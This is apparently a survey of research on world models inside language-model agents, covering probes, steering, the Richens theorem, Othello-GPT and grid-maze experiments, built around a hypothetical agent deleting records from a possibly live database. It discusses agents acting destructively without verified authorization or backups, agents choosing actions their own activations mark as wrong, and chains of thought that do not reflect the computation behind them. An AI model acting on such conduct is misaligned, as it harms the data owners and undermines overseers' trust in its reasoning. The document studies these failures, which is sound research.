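# Internal world models in language-model agents: what they encode about risk and about what must be checked

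## What an agent needs to know about its environment, and how researchers look for it

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, sending requests to outside software and reading the results until the task is over. Companies use such agents to fix code, fill in web forms and administer servers. An agent administering a server sees only text about it, some of it out of date and some of it missing, so a good result depends on how well the information inside the model's neural network matches the actual server. That information is the agent's internal world model. Researchers disagree about how much of a world model these networks have, and in particular about whether it includes information about which actions would do damage and which facts nobody has checked.

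The question is more pressing for agents than for chatbots because a reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, while an agent's mistake persists outside the conversation and often cannot be undone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that when an agent makes an unverified assumption at step two, every later step depends on it.

### The agent loop

Suppose an employee tells an agent with access to the company's database to delete customer records more than seven years old. The software around the model assembles a prompt from this instruction, a description of the available tools, and the history, which is a log of everything the agent has done and received. The network converts the prompt into hidden states, or activations, which consist of one vector, typically of several thousand numbers, for every layer and every token (a word or piece of a word). It uses these to generate new text. Part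 of the text is usually reasoning, called the chain of thought, and the rest is a tool call, a structured request that makes outside software do something, in this case run a database command. A parser turns the text into an executable action. *DORA Explorer* (2026) specifies that text that cannot be parsed and actions that are not feasible count as invalid. The software adds the database's reply, called the observation, to the end of the log and runs the model again on the longer log.

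In this basic design, only the log carries over from one step to the next. Anything the hidden states contain about this particular database must come from the log or from general knowledge acquired in training. So if the log is identical for the test copy of the database and the live one, the hidden states are identical too, and no measurement of the network could show which copy the agent is about to change. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues make a related point about websites in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*: identical internal computations can lead to different outcomes because the site has changed in the meantime.

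Observations can also omit some of an action's effects. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a file and prints nothing informative. The state has still changed, so an attempt to read the file many steps later will fail. A database might also report that 48,210 rows were deleted without mentioning the invoices deleted along with them.

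### The formal picture

Most of this literature describes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of acting on a system that one cannot fully see. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets it out with these symbols:

- sₜ is the state at step t: how things really stand in the operating environment, meaning the systems, data, permissions and people that the agent's tool calls can in fact affect. It includes every row, every backup, and which copy is on the other end of the connection.
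- aₜ is the action, in this case a tool call.
- p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the transition rule, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. It is a probability because commands sometimes fail or time out.
- oₜ is the observation, and p(oₜ | sₜ) is the probability of receiving it in a given state.
- hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is the history.
- g is the task, and r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward, a number for how well an action serves it.
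- π(aₜ | hₜ, g) is the policy, the probability of each action given the history and the task. In a language-model agent, the network plays this part.

The agent has no access to sₜ. The best it could do is hold a belief, bₜ(s) = p(sₜ = s | hₜ), which assigns a probability to every possible state given the history. The standard update, which Zhu describes, applies the transition rule to the old belief to account for the last action, multiplies each state's resulting probability by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results to sum to one.

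In an example with invented numbers, the log so far justifies 90% confidence that the database is the test copy and 10% that it is the live one. The agent asks for the server's name, which doesn't change the database, and gets back a name containing "prod". If 95% of live servers and 5% of test servers have such names, the weight on "live" is now 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the weight on "test" is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The belief in "live" therefore rises from 10% to 68%.

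Action value is how good the expected outcome is if the agent takes a given action now. Suppose clearing the test copy is worth 1, deleting from the live one is worth −100, and stopping is worth 0. Before the query, deletion has a value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so stopping is better. An agent that could learn for certain which copy it had would delete in nine cases out of ten and stop in the tenth, for an expected value of 0.9. The difference between that 0.9 and the 0 from stopping is the expected value of perfect state information, which Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute for an agent in a grid maze in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. It is a reasonable formal measure of whether a fact needs checking. If both copies were equally disposable, it would be zero however unsure the agent was, so uncertainty alone does not make a fact worth checking.

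The value of an action is hard to measure outside toy settings. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculate the value of a move in a maze from the shortest remaining path on the part of the map revealed so far, and estimate the value of a click in a simulated web shop from 40 sampled continuations. Researchers can't run 40 continuations of a deletion from a live database, which is probably a large part of why so much of the evidence comes from mazes and simulated shops.

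Nobody programs these sums into a language model, either. They describe what an ideal agent would compute, and experiments are needed to find out whether a network does anything similar. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) gives a pessimistic answer. It argues that agents lack a sufficient statistic of the history (a summary that keeps everything relevant to the next decision) and that reasoning over raw text will not supply one. It therefore recommends that designers keep the belief outside the network.

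### What the agent must represent before it deletes anything

In the database case the agent needs at least the following. The right-hand column supposes a fairly ordinary log.

| What it must represent | In the example | Where the log leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | Which records are more than seven years old | Verified: a count query returned 48,210 rows |
| What the command does | Deletes those rows and, through a cascade rule, the invoices attached to them | Assumed: the agent never read the table's rules |
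| Whether anyone can undo it | Last night's backup, or no backup | Assumed |
| Which copy this is | Test or live | Assumed, from the word "staging" in a configuration file |
| Authorization: whether the agent has permission to act on this system | The employee may or may not be entitled to order deletions from the live database | Assumed: the instruction mentions only "the database" |

The agent also has to represent what is in the right-hand column. If it stores "this is the test copy" without also storing "I inferred this from a word in a configuration file", it has no reason to check again.

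There is some evidence that agents lose this distinction. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared agents that plan only from observed facts with agents that fill in the gaps and plan all the way to the goal. In one maze, they supplied statistics about the hidden layout, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time. Models that wrote out a formal planning problem entered these statistics nearly as though they were facts. The researchers had asked these models to fill in missing information, and the statistics were accurate, so the finding is more about how models record guesses than about recklessness. But uncertainty is hard to express in the planning language the models used, and a guess in the file looks just like an observation.

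Checking doesn't help if an agent checks the wrong things. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to split a dinner bill. It confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. The paper's method lets read-only actions go straight through. Before any action that changes something, the model states what the action should accomplish, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and then looks for evidence of each. For the deletion, the model might list the possibility that an environment variable overrides the configuration file and points to the live server, which it could check with a read-only query. On the harder tasks of AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, the success rate was 84.7% with this method, against 69.8% for the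 best competing method. The paper's own runs all used the same underlying model, so the model was able to find at least some of the facts it missed without the method.

### Three things that go by the name "world model"

An internal world model is information in a model's activations about the state of its environment and how actions would change it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for one in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, as it solves grid mazes. Classifiers trained on the activations label every cell as agent, goal, wall or open floor, and the labels together form a decoded map. The counterpart for the database would be a pattern in the activations that differs between the live copy and the test copy.

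A written world model is a description that the model, or software around it, keeps as text or data. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) sorts these descriptions into free prose, structured records and executable code. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), the record is a map whose origin is the agent's starting cell. When a wall is reported three steps ahead, the wall is added to the map and the cells in between are marked as empty. Cells not covered by any observation stay off the map. A database agent might keep a note reading "connected to staging, backup exists". Anyone can inspect such a note, but it may be false or may differ from what the model's activations encode.

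A simulator is a separate model that predicts what the environment would return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model in this sense, as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the current action. Long and colleagues build a simulator from recorded logs and require it to treat anything missing from its record of the current session as unknown, never as absent. The same rule would suit the deletion agent well.

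Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others. For example, a company could attach an excellent simulator to an agent whose own activations encode nothing about backups. Zhu gives a similar warning about a single network, which can predict plausible text without correctly predicting what an unfamiliar action would do. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) list seven components that an agent's world model should have, and say that what exists is usually fragments spread over prompts, weights, stored data, tools and controller code.

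### Probes, steering and chain of thought

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from hidden states. To build one for the database, a researcher would collect many recorded moments just before a delete command and label each "live" or "test". They would save the hidden state z from one layer and one token position, then fit a logistic regression, p(live | z) = σ(w·z + b), where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher leaves the language model unchanged and evaluates the probe on recordings not used for fitting.

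The token a probe reads determines whether it can predict an error before the model writes it. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reads the last token of a finished tool call, so its probes assess a call the model has already written. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Its agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to choose from a list of actions available on a web page, and in 32.6% of 2,071 cases it produced an action that was not on the list. The probe predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80.

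Three scores recur in this work:

- Accuracy is the share of cases the probe gets right. It misleads when one answer is rare. If 1% of deletions hit a live database, a probe that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1.
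- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts of true and false positives and negatives: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives about 0.

These scales differ, and the same result can look much better on one than on another. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports counts for a probe of tool necessity, meaning whether the model needs an outside tool to get a task right. On GPT-OSS, the probe correctly flagged 760 steps that needed a tool and missed 267. Of the steps that didn't need one, it correctly passed 741 and wrongly flagged 225. These counts give an accuracy of 75% and an MCC of 0.51.

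A probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden state, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing the hidden state during a run, typically by adding a vector, and watching whether behaviour changes. Aghzal and colleagues pushed activations along a probe direction and corrected 85% of the invented actions, but broke 7% of the valid ones. At the error rate in their data, steering every step would repair about 277 actions in a thousand and spoil about 47. However, a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect, which suggests that the direction reflected the page format at least as much as any general sense of what exists on a website.

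An agent's chain of thought is easy to read but does not necessarily reflect the computation that produced its action. Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the text did include a stated decision, it came a median of 523 tokens after the preference had settled.

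### Encoded, accurate and complete, used

The evidence addresses three questions: whether the information is encoded in the activations, whether it is accurate and complete, and whether the agent's choice of action depends on it. Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, under which activations represent a property only if the system uses the information for its task and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The paper rejects the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats accuracy and use as separate standards, and adds coherence and uniformity across domains.

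The deletion agent can fail at any of the three. If its log contains no evidence of which copy of the database it has, its hidden states cannot encode that information. If the log contains a configuration file with the value "staging", the hidden states may carry a clear signal for "test copy" that a probe reads easily, but the signal is false because the environment variable overrides the file. Or the agent may identify the copy correctly while its activations encode nothing about the cascade rule, so when it deletes the old records, it also removes the invoices attached to them.

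In the remaining case, the activations separate live from test and the answer is "live", but the agent sends the command anyway. Two studies suggest this can happen. In Luo and colleagues' maze, a probe picked out the best move but the model chose a worse one at 34% to 58% of decision points, depending on the model. Okcu and colleagues report three failures in which a model chose to go ahead even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

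They measure such cases by the belief-action gap, the expected value an agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own belief. In the earlier example, an agent that is 90% sure the database is the test copy and deletes it immediately gives up 9.1 relative to stopping. That figure assumes the agent considers ruining the live database as bad as the company does. If its choices imply that it considers this much less bad, deleting may be consistent with its belief, and the problem is its preferences.

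The two failures need different fixes. Printing the server's name in the prompt would help an agent that has no information about which copy of the database it is on, but it would do little for an agent whose activations already encode that the database is live and which deletes the records anyway.

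## Theory and synthetic worlds: must a capable agent contain a world model?

An agent that keeps succeeding in an environment must get information about it from somewhere, but researchers disagree about whether that information must amount to a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps looking and reacting needs no internal copy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question mathematically in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, then anyone who can query its policy can work out how the environment responds to actions. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

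Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem was an earlier attempt to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is also true of a controller that does the same thing in every state.

### What the theorem assumes and proves

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state. The agent can choose from at least two actions, the transition rule stays the same over time, and every state is reachable from every other.

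A goal is a set of states or actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can allow alternative sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

Competence is relative to the best possible policy. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n and every possible starting state,

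P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best policy achieves it).

The theorem then gives an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), calculated from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error bound has goal depth in its denominator, so even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long goals. If the true probability is 0.7 and the agent does half as well as the best policy, the bound falls from 0.20 at depth 21 to 0.06 at depth 201.

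### A worked example with two states

Suppose a server is either up or down, and an agent can restart it or wait. Restarting the server when it is down brings it up with probability 0.7. A running server occasionally crashes. An outsider who doesn't know the 0.7 probability can recover it by giving the agent goals and watching only its first action for each one.

The server starts in the up state, and the agent can meet its goal in two ways. If it begins by restarting, at most k of the next ten restarts from the down state must succeed. If it begins by waiting, more than k must succeed. Each restart has a 0.7 chance of success whatever the agent does, so its only real decision is which alternative to choose.

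| k | Chance that at most k succeed | Chance that more than k succeed | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Wait |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Wait |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Restart |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Restart |

The best agent switches from waiting to restarting at k = 7. The published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by the number of attempts, 10, which gives an estimate of 0.65. More attempts would give a finer estimate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. The goal has depth 21, because the opening action counts as one sub-goal and each of the 10 attempts counts as two. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields the whole transition rule.

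Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, each of which had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents had between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works, but because these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, it is no evidence that a network without a built-in model would acquire one.

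### Why agents that look one step ahead are exempt

A second theorem in the same paper concerns myopic agents, whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action. Even an optimal myopic agent's policy provides no information about the transition probabilities.

To see why, suppose that restarting and waiting have the same effect, and that either leaves the server up with probability p. Both actions are then equally good for any goal about the next state, so every policy is optimal whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, and p can't be inferred from the policy. It could still be inferred using the counting goals in the previous example, because they require the agent to compare the chances of different totals over many attempts. More generally, a myopic agent only needs to choose the right action for each immediate target, which it can do without estimating how likely the action is to work.

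### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that every state is reachable from every other, because the agent must return to the same state many times and repeat the same action. This assumption excludes irreversible actions, such as deleting a database that has no backup. The guarantee therefore does not cover the kind of action that section 1 used as its example of danger.

Rare harms are a problem even when they are reversible. Suppose that one restart in a thousand corrupts the disk, and that the agent can repair it. Over ten restarts there is a 99% chance of no corruption, so an agent that models the risk as zero makes the same choice as one that models it correctly. With counting goals like those above, their choices first differ at 693 attempts, a depth of 1,387. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a finite horizon may never have to learn some low-probability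 transitions. They treat this as a matter of resolution, which is reasonable for their purposes because their goals only distinguish success from failure. But when some outcomes are more harmful than others, a one-in-a-thousand outcome can easily decide whether an action is worth taking.

The theorem implies little about whether an agent represents permission. If the database accepts a delete command, the records disappear whether or not anyone authorized the agent to send it. The transition is the same in both cases, so even a perfect transition model doesn't distinguish them. An access control that refuses the command would be different, because a competent agent has to predict the refusal.

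Real agents are also competent at only some goals. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, proved a narrower theorem for this case. If an agent reliably achieves a set of intended results, such as picking up any block with nothing on top of it, it must have a partial world model, which makes predictions only for the relevant states and actions. They regard the partiality as a strength. In their tabletop robotics tasks, a planner searched fewer options and earned higher rewards with partial models than with full ones. But the planner needs an accurate list of feasible actions. With an inaccurate list, it failed badly when its search was limited, even though it had a perfect simulator.

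Having only a partial model seems less desirable in the database example. An agent that is good at removing old customer records needs a model of those records, but it needs a model of the attached invoices only if some goal it is competent at depends on them.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds when the agent sees only part of its environment, as every language-model agent does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to that case and to agents that choose actions at random.

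The failure rate has to be below one half for random agents. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin to choose its first action in every bet, and its choices would provide no information.

The result for partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can move at random and will eventually make all the attempts it needs. It never has to find out where it is, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. But it must have the transition probability that decides the initial bet. In the database example, this would be like knowing how live and test databases respond to commands without knowing which one the agent is connected to.

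The result also depends on goals that refer to the true state. It fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, because when every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal with no information about the transitions. This kind of goal seems closer to how people often judge language-model agents. For example, if the score depends on a message that the command completed, an agent can get a perfect score without modeling anything the message omits.

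### Othello-GPT

The theorem shows that the information is somewhere in the policy, but not whether a network stores it in a form that resembles a map or a board. The best-known evidence on that question comes from a board game.

In Othello, a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, and one move can change squares far away. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model has about 25 million parameters and that more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

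The model could have predicted moves by memorizing which ones tend to follow which. To test this, the researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations, and the probes recovered the board. They then edited the activations to correspond to a board that the moves so far had not produced, and the model's predictions changed to match it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the encoded board plays a causal role. The original, slightly weaker claim was that the board representation can control the model's behaviour "in certain situations".

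The first probes had to be non-linear, which left some doubt about whether the network represented the board or the probe computed it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) removed much of that doubt. It showed that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for "black" across all turns does badly. A failed probe may therefore just mean that the researcher chose the wrong label. Linear probes for the relative labels worked, and the researchers could control the predicted moves by adding vectors to the activations.

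The finding also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without labelled examples.

Othello is an easy case in one respect, because the moves in the model's input completely determine the board, while an agent's log often leaves out information that matters.

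### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true street map is known. They then asked the models for routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. The directions were nearly always valid, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from them was incoherent and included streets that do not exist.

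The two tests of coherence come from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in automata theory. In a finite-state system, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both.

- Compression: if two routes end at the same corner with the same destination ahead, the model should accept the same continuations after each.
- Distinction: if two routes end in different states, some continuations are legal after one and illegal after the other, and the model should separate the routes by those continuations.

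A model trained on random walks through the city scored 100% for compression when the test looked one turn ahead, but only 50% when the test used longer continuations. So in half the cases, the model accepted a continuation after one route to a corner and rejected it after another route to the same corner. A one-turn test can hardly detect this, because the same few turns are legal at most corners in a street grid.

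This caused problems when the model had to take detours. After the researchers replaced some of its turns with other legal turns, as a road closure might, it often failed to produce a valid route, whereas a driver with an accurate map would find another way.

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT from the original project, one trained on synthetic games of random legal moves and the other on championship games. By their measures, only the model trained on synthetic games recovered the true board. It also still produced nearly perfect games with detours, while the championship model failed immediately. Strong players avoid bad moves, so championship games leave out many legal positions, and the championship model probably had no reliable way to continue from them for that reason.

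### Orbits and the inductive-bias test

A model could pass a coherence test and still organize its information in a way that is useless for new tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper by Vafa and colleagues, introduces a test for this. The researchers give a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examine how it extrapolates. If the model has learned the true state of a system, it should treat inputs with the same state alike on the new task and distinguish inputs whose states differ.

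Their main example follows the history of astronomy, in which Kepler described how the planets move and Newton then found the force law behind the motion. The researchers trained a model to predict orbits, then adapted it to predict the force vectors acting on the planets. A model inclined towards Newtonian mechanics should learn this second task easily. This model predicted orbits well, but it did not extrapolate as Newton's law requires.

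In Othello, the same test showed that models learning a new task tend to treat two different boards alike if they have the same legal next moves. This is compatible with the probe results, which showed that the board is present in the activations. It suggests that a model adapting to a new task may rely on something coarser than the information a probe can find. Models that did better on the test also did better after training on other tasks that depend on the true state.

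### Why the proof and the failures are compatible

The taxi model is consistent with the theorem, even though it navigates well with a bad map. The theorem requires competence at every goal up to a certain depth and from every starting state. The taxi model navigates well only on routes like those in its training data, and a detour puts it in a state from which it is not competent. Predicting a legal next turn does not meet the requirement either, because it is a one-step goal, which the second theorem does not cover.

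The theorem predicts failures of this kind. In the server example, if the agent's model puts the chance of a successful restart at 0.4 when it is really 0.7, the agent will switch at about k = 4 and bet on an alternative with a 5% chance over one with a 95% chance. Any sufficiently large error must produce a bad choice on some goal, though testing may not have covered that goal.

The orbit result needs a different explanation. The training task didn't require Newton's law, because one can predict an orbit from Kepler's laws without any notion of force. The theorem doesn't require it either, since it covers only the probabilities of the next state. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that an agent can be optimal at every goal in one environment without encoding which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. Adapting to changed environments requires more knowledge of causes.

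The theorem shows that the agent's choices determine the transition probabilities, but it leaves open how the agent organizes that information internally. A huge lookup table of correct first actions would satisfy the theorem without containing anything that resembles a map. This is compatible with Zhu's broad view that a policy can contain a world model implicitly, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. But it means the proof does not guarantee that a probe will find a neat "live or test" signal in a capable agent.

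Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) blame the failures on the training objective. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, they argue that predicting text differs from modelling how a system changes, because many states can produce the same description. In a game they specified in written rules, agents that worked directly with the game's state won about 79% of the time, against 11% for language models. This is weak evidence for their argument because it comes from a single game, and the higher-scoring agents had trained on that game in a simulator while the language models worked from text. The two versions of Othello-GPT are a cleaner comparison. Both learned by predicting the next move, but only the one with broad training data formed an accurate representation of the board. In these small worlds at least, the range of situations in training seems to matter more than the objective.

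This makes a good record from the database agent hard to interpret. A thousand successful deletions on test copies show that the agent can handle test copies, but it could have completed them without modelling cascade rules at all, because nobody counts the loss of linked invoices as a failure on a disposable copy.

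## Readouts of task state from agents' activations

Othello-GPT and the taxi model each learned one small world from many examples. A language-model agent usually first encounters its environment in the prompt, so any internal model of that environment has to form as the network processes the prompt. Researchers have looked for such internal models by training probes on the activations of language models solving small planning tasks. The probes recover a fair amount of information, but the prompt already stated much of it.

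### The whole state, or only what the goal requires

In early attempts, some researchers recovered objects and their relations from activations, while others failed on similar tasks. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, argued that these results differed because many tasks don't require the complete state. A model that only has to count the objects in each box doesn't need to track which object is in which box, so a probe for locations could fail even if the model represents everything the task requires.

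They used the idea of a state abstraction from reinforcement learning. This is a function that simplifies the state by treating some different states as the same. How far it can simplify depends on what it has to preserve:

- To preserve the dynamics, it may merge two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities.
- To preserve action values, it may merge them only if every action has the same value in both, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.
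- To preserve the best policy, it may merge them whenever the same action is best in both.

Suppose deleting old records is the right choice both on a test copy and on a live database with a fresh backup. An abstraction that preserves only the best policy could merge the two cases, and the agent would then keep no information about the backup.

Li and colleagues tested this with a text puzzle about a row of containers. The prompt gives the starting arrangement of objects, the desired arrangement and sometimes the moves made so far, and the model writes the remaining moves. Two-layer probes read the hidden state from which the model generates its next action. The researchers rescaled each probe's score x to a recovery rate, (x − ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the score of random guessing, so 0% means chance and 100% means perfect recovery. These are the rates for Mistral-7B after fine-tuning, when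 it solved 92% of the puzzles:

| Information | What requires it | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | Only the full state | 18% |
| Which objects each container holds now | Dynamics | 9% |
| Where the agent is | Dynamics and action values | 99% |
| Which objects are within reach | Action values | 95% |
| Which containers to visit, in order | Action values | 59% |
| Which object to handle next | Action values and best policy | 83% |
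| Where that object is relative to the agent | Best policy | 92% |

The hidden state encoded most of what the model needed for its next move but little else about the room. When the researchers added a painting task that made colour matter, the score of a probe for whether a nearby object still had the wrong colour rose from 0% to 38%. Adding random legal moves to the training examples did not make the representation more general. This is a little surprising given the Othello result, where broader training data was the deciding factor, although the fine-tuning here was brief and the model still only had to write moves.

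The missing information was elsewhere in the network. In Llama-2-13B, probes recovered the containers' contents at a rate of 96% from the activations at the words naming each object, compared with 8% at the point of choosing an action. A transformer can fetch information from earlier tokens through attention, so a failed probe at the last token doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Li and colleagues also point out that experiments on Othello can't distinguish a general world model from a goal-oriented one, because the legal moves nearly determine the board.

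### Rebuilding a grid cell by cell

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues decoded a whole map from GPT-OSS-20B without fine-tuning it. The model received a grid as text, with one token per cell, and chose one step at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from empty rooms to dense mazes.

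The researchers saved activations at layers 7, 15 and 23. They took them from the three formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts reasoning, and from the corresponding three tokens between the reasoning and the action. To decode a cell, they attached its coordinates to the activations, and the probe classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding (for positions outside a smaller grid). Repeating this for every pair of coordinates produced the map.

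A two-layer probe on layer 15 labelled about 70% of cells correctly, with a peak of 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly on those grids, and the researchers concluded that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. That conclusion seems too strong. A linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to a separate contribution from the coordinates, so it can't represent the rule "this cell is the goal if the activations place the goal at these coordinates", however simply the model encodes the goal's position. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test of whether the encoding is linear.

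The 70% figure may partly reflect the grids' fixed borders. The outer edge of the example grid in the prompt is solid wall, and if that is true of all the grids, 40 of the 121 cells in an 11×11 grid are predictable from the grid's size alone. The results for the agent and the goal are more informative, because their positions vary. The probe found 72% to 100% of true agent cells and 83% to 99% of true goal cells, depending on grid size, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring cells. Even on 15×15 grids, the single most likely cell was on average less than two steps from the true one, compared with nearly nine steps between two random cells inside the grid. The probe was worse at finding walls, which also matter in a maze.

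The probes' map accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. But a probe trained to predict the agent's next ten moves got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after (chance is 25%). Activations from before reasoning were better for predicting sequences of five or more moves, though accuracy was low, at 7.3% for five correct moves in a row (chance is 0.1%). As in the container puzzle, the activations closest to the action contained more about the next move and less about the surroundings. A probe meant to check which database an agent is connected to might therefore work better before the agent reasons than just before it sends the command.

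### Whether the moves fit the decoded map

An agent with a wrong map can make a move that is bad on the true grid but sensible on its own map. To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map, and compared both with the agent's actual moves.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
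|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. But some of these moves must match the decoded map by luck. In an open room, two of the four directions are often optimal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being optimal on a slightly inaccurate map. In the densest mazes, where fewer moves are optimal, the share was only 37%.

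A bigger problem is that the agent's moves fit the true grid better than the decoded map at every size. If the agent acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better. So the probe probably lost information that the agent had. The researchers think the loss comes from reducing a blurred position to a single cell. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the moves fit the decoded map better than the true grid. But more candidates also give any move more chances to count as optimal.

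They also replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal stood somewhere else. Doing this at a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Doing it at all layers at once did change the move, but only at the tokens of the grid itself or the token just before the action. It did not change the move at the end of the prompt, where the probe had found the map.

### A key with nothing to unlock

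In other grids, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third layout with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

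Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how keys work and stressed that the agent needs one to open a door. The agent could see the entire grid, which had no door, so the error wasn't due to missing information in the prompt. It remains unclear whether the activations represented the key as useless, because the map probe had no label for keys.

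### Predicting success at each step

Besides a map of its surroundings, an agent could encode how well its task is going. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Llama-2-7B agents they had fine-tuned on two text simulators, ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments) and ALFWorld (household chores).

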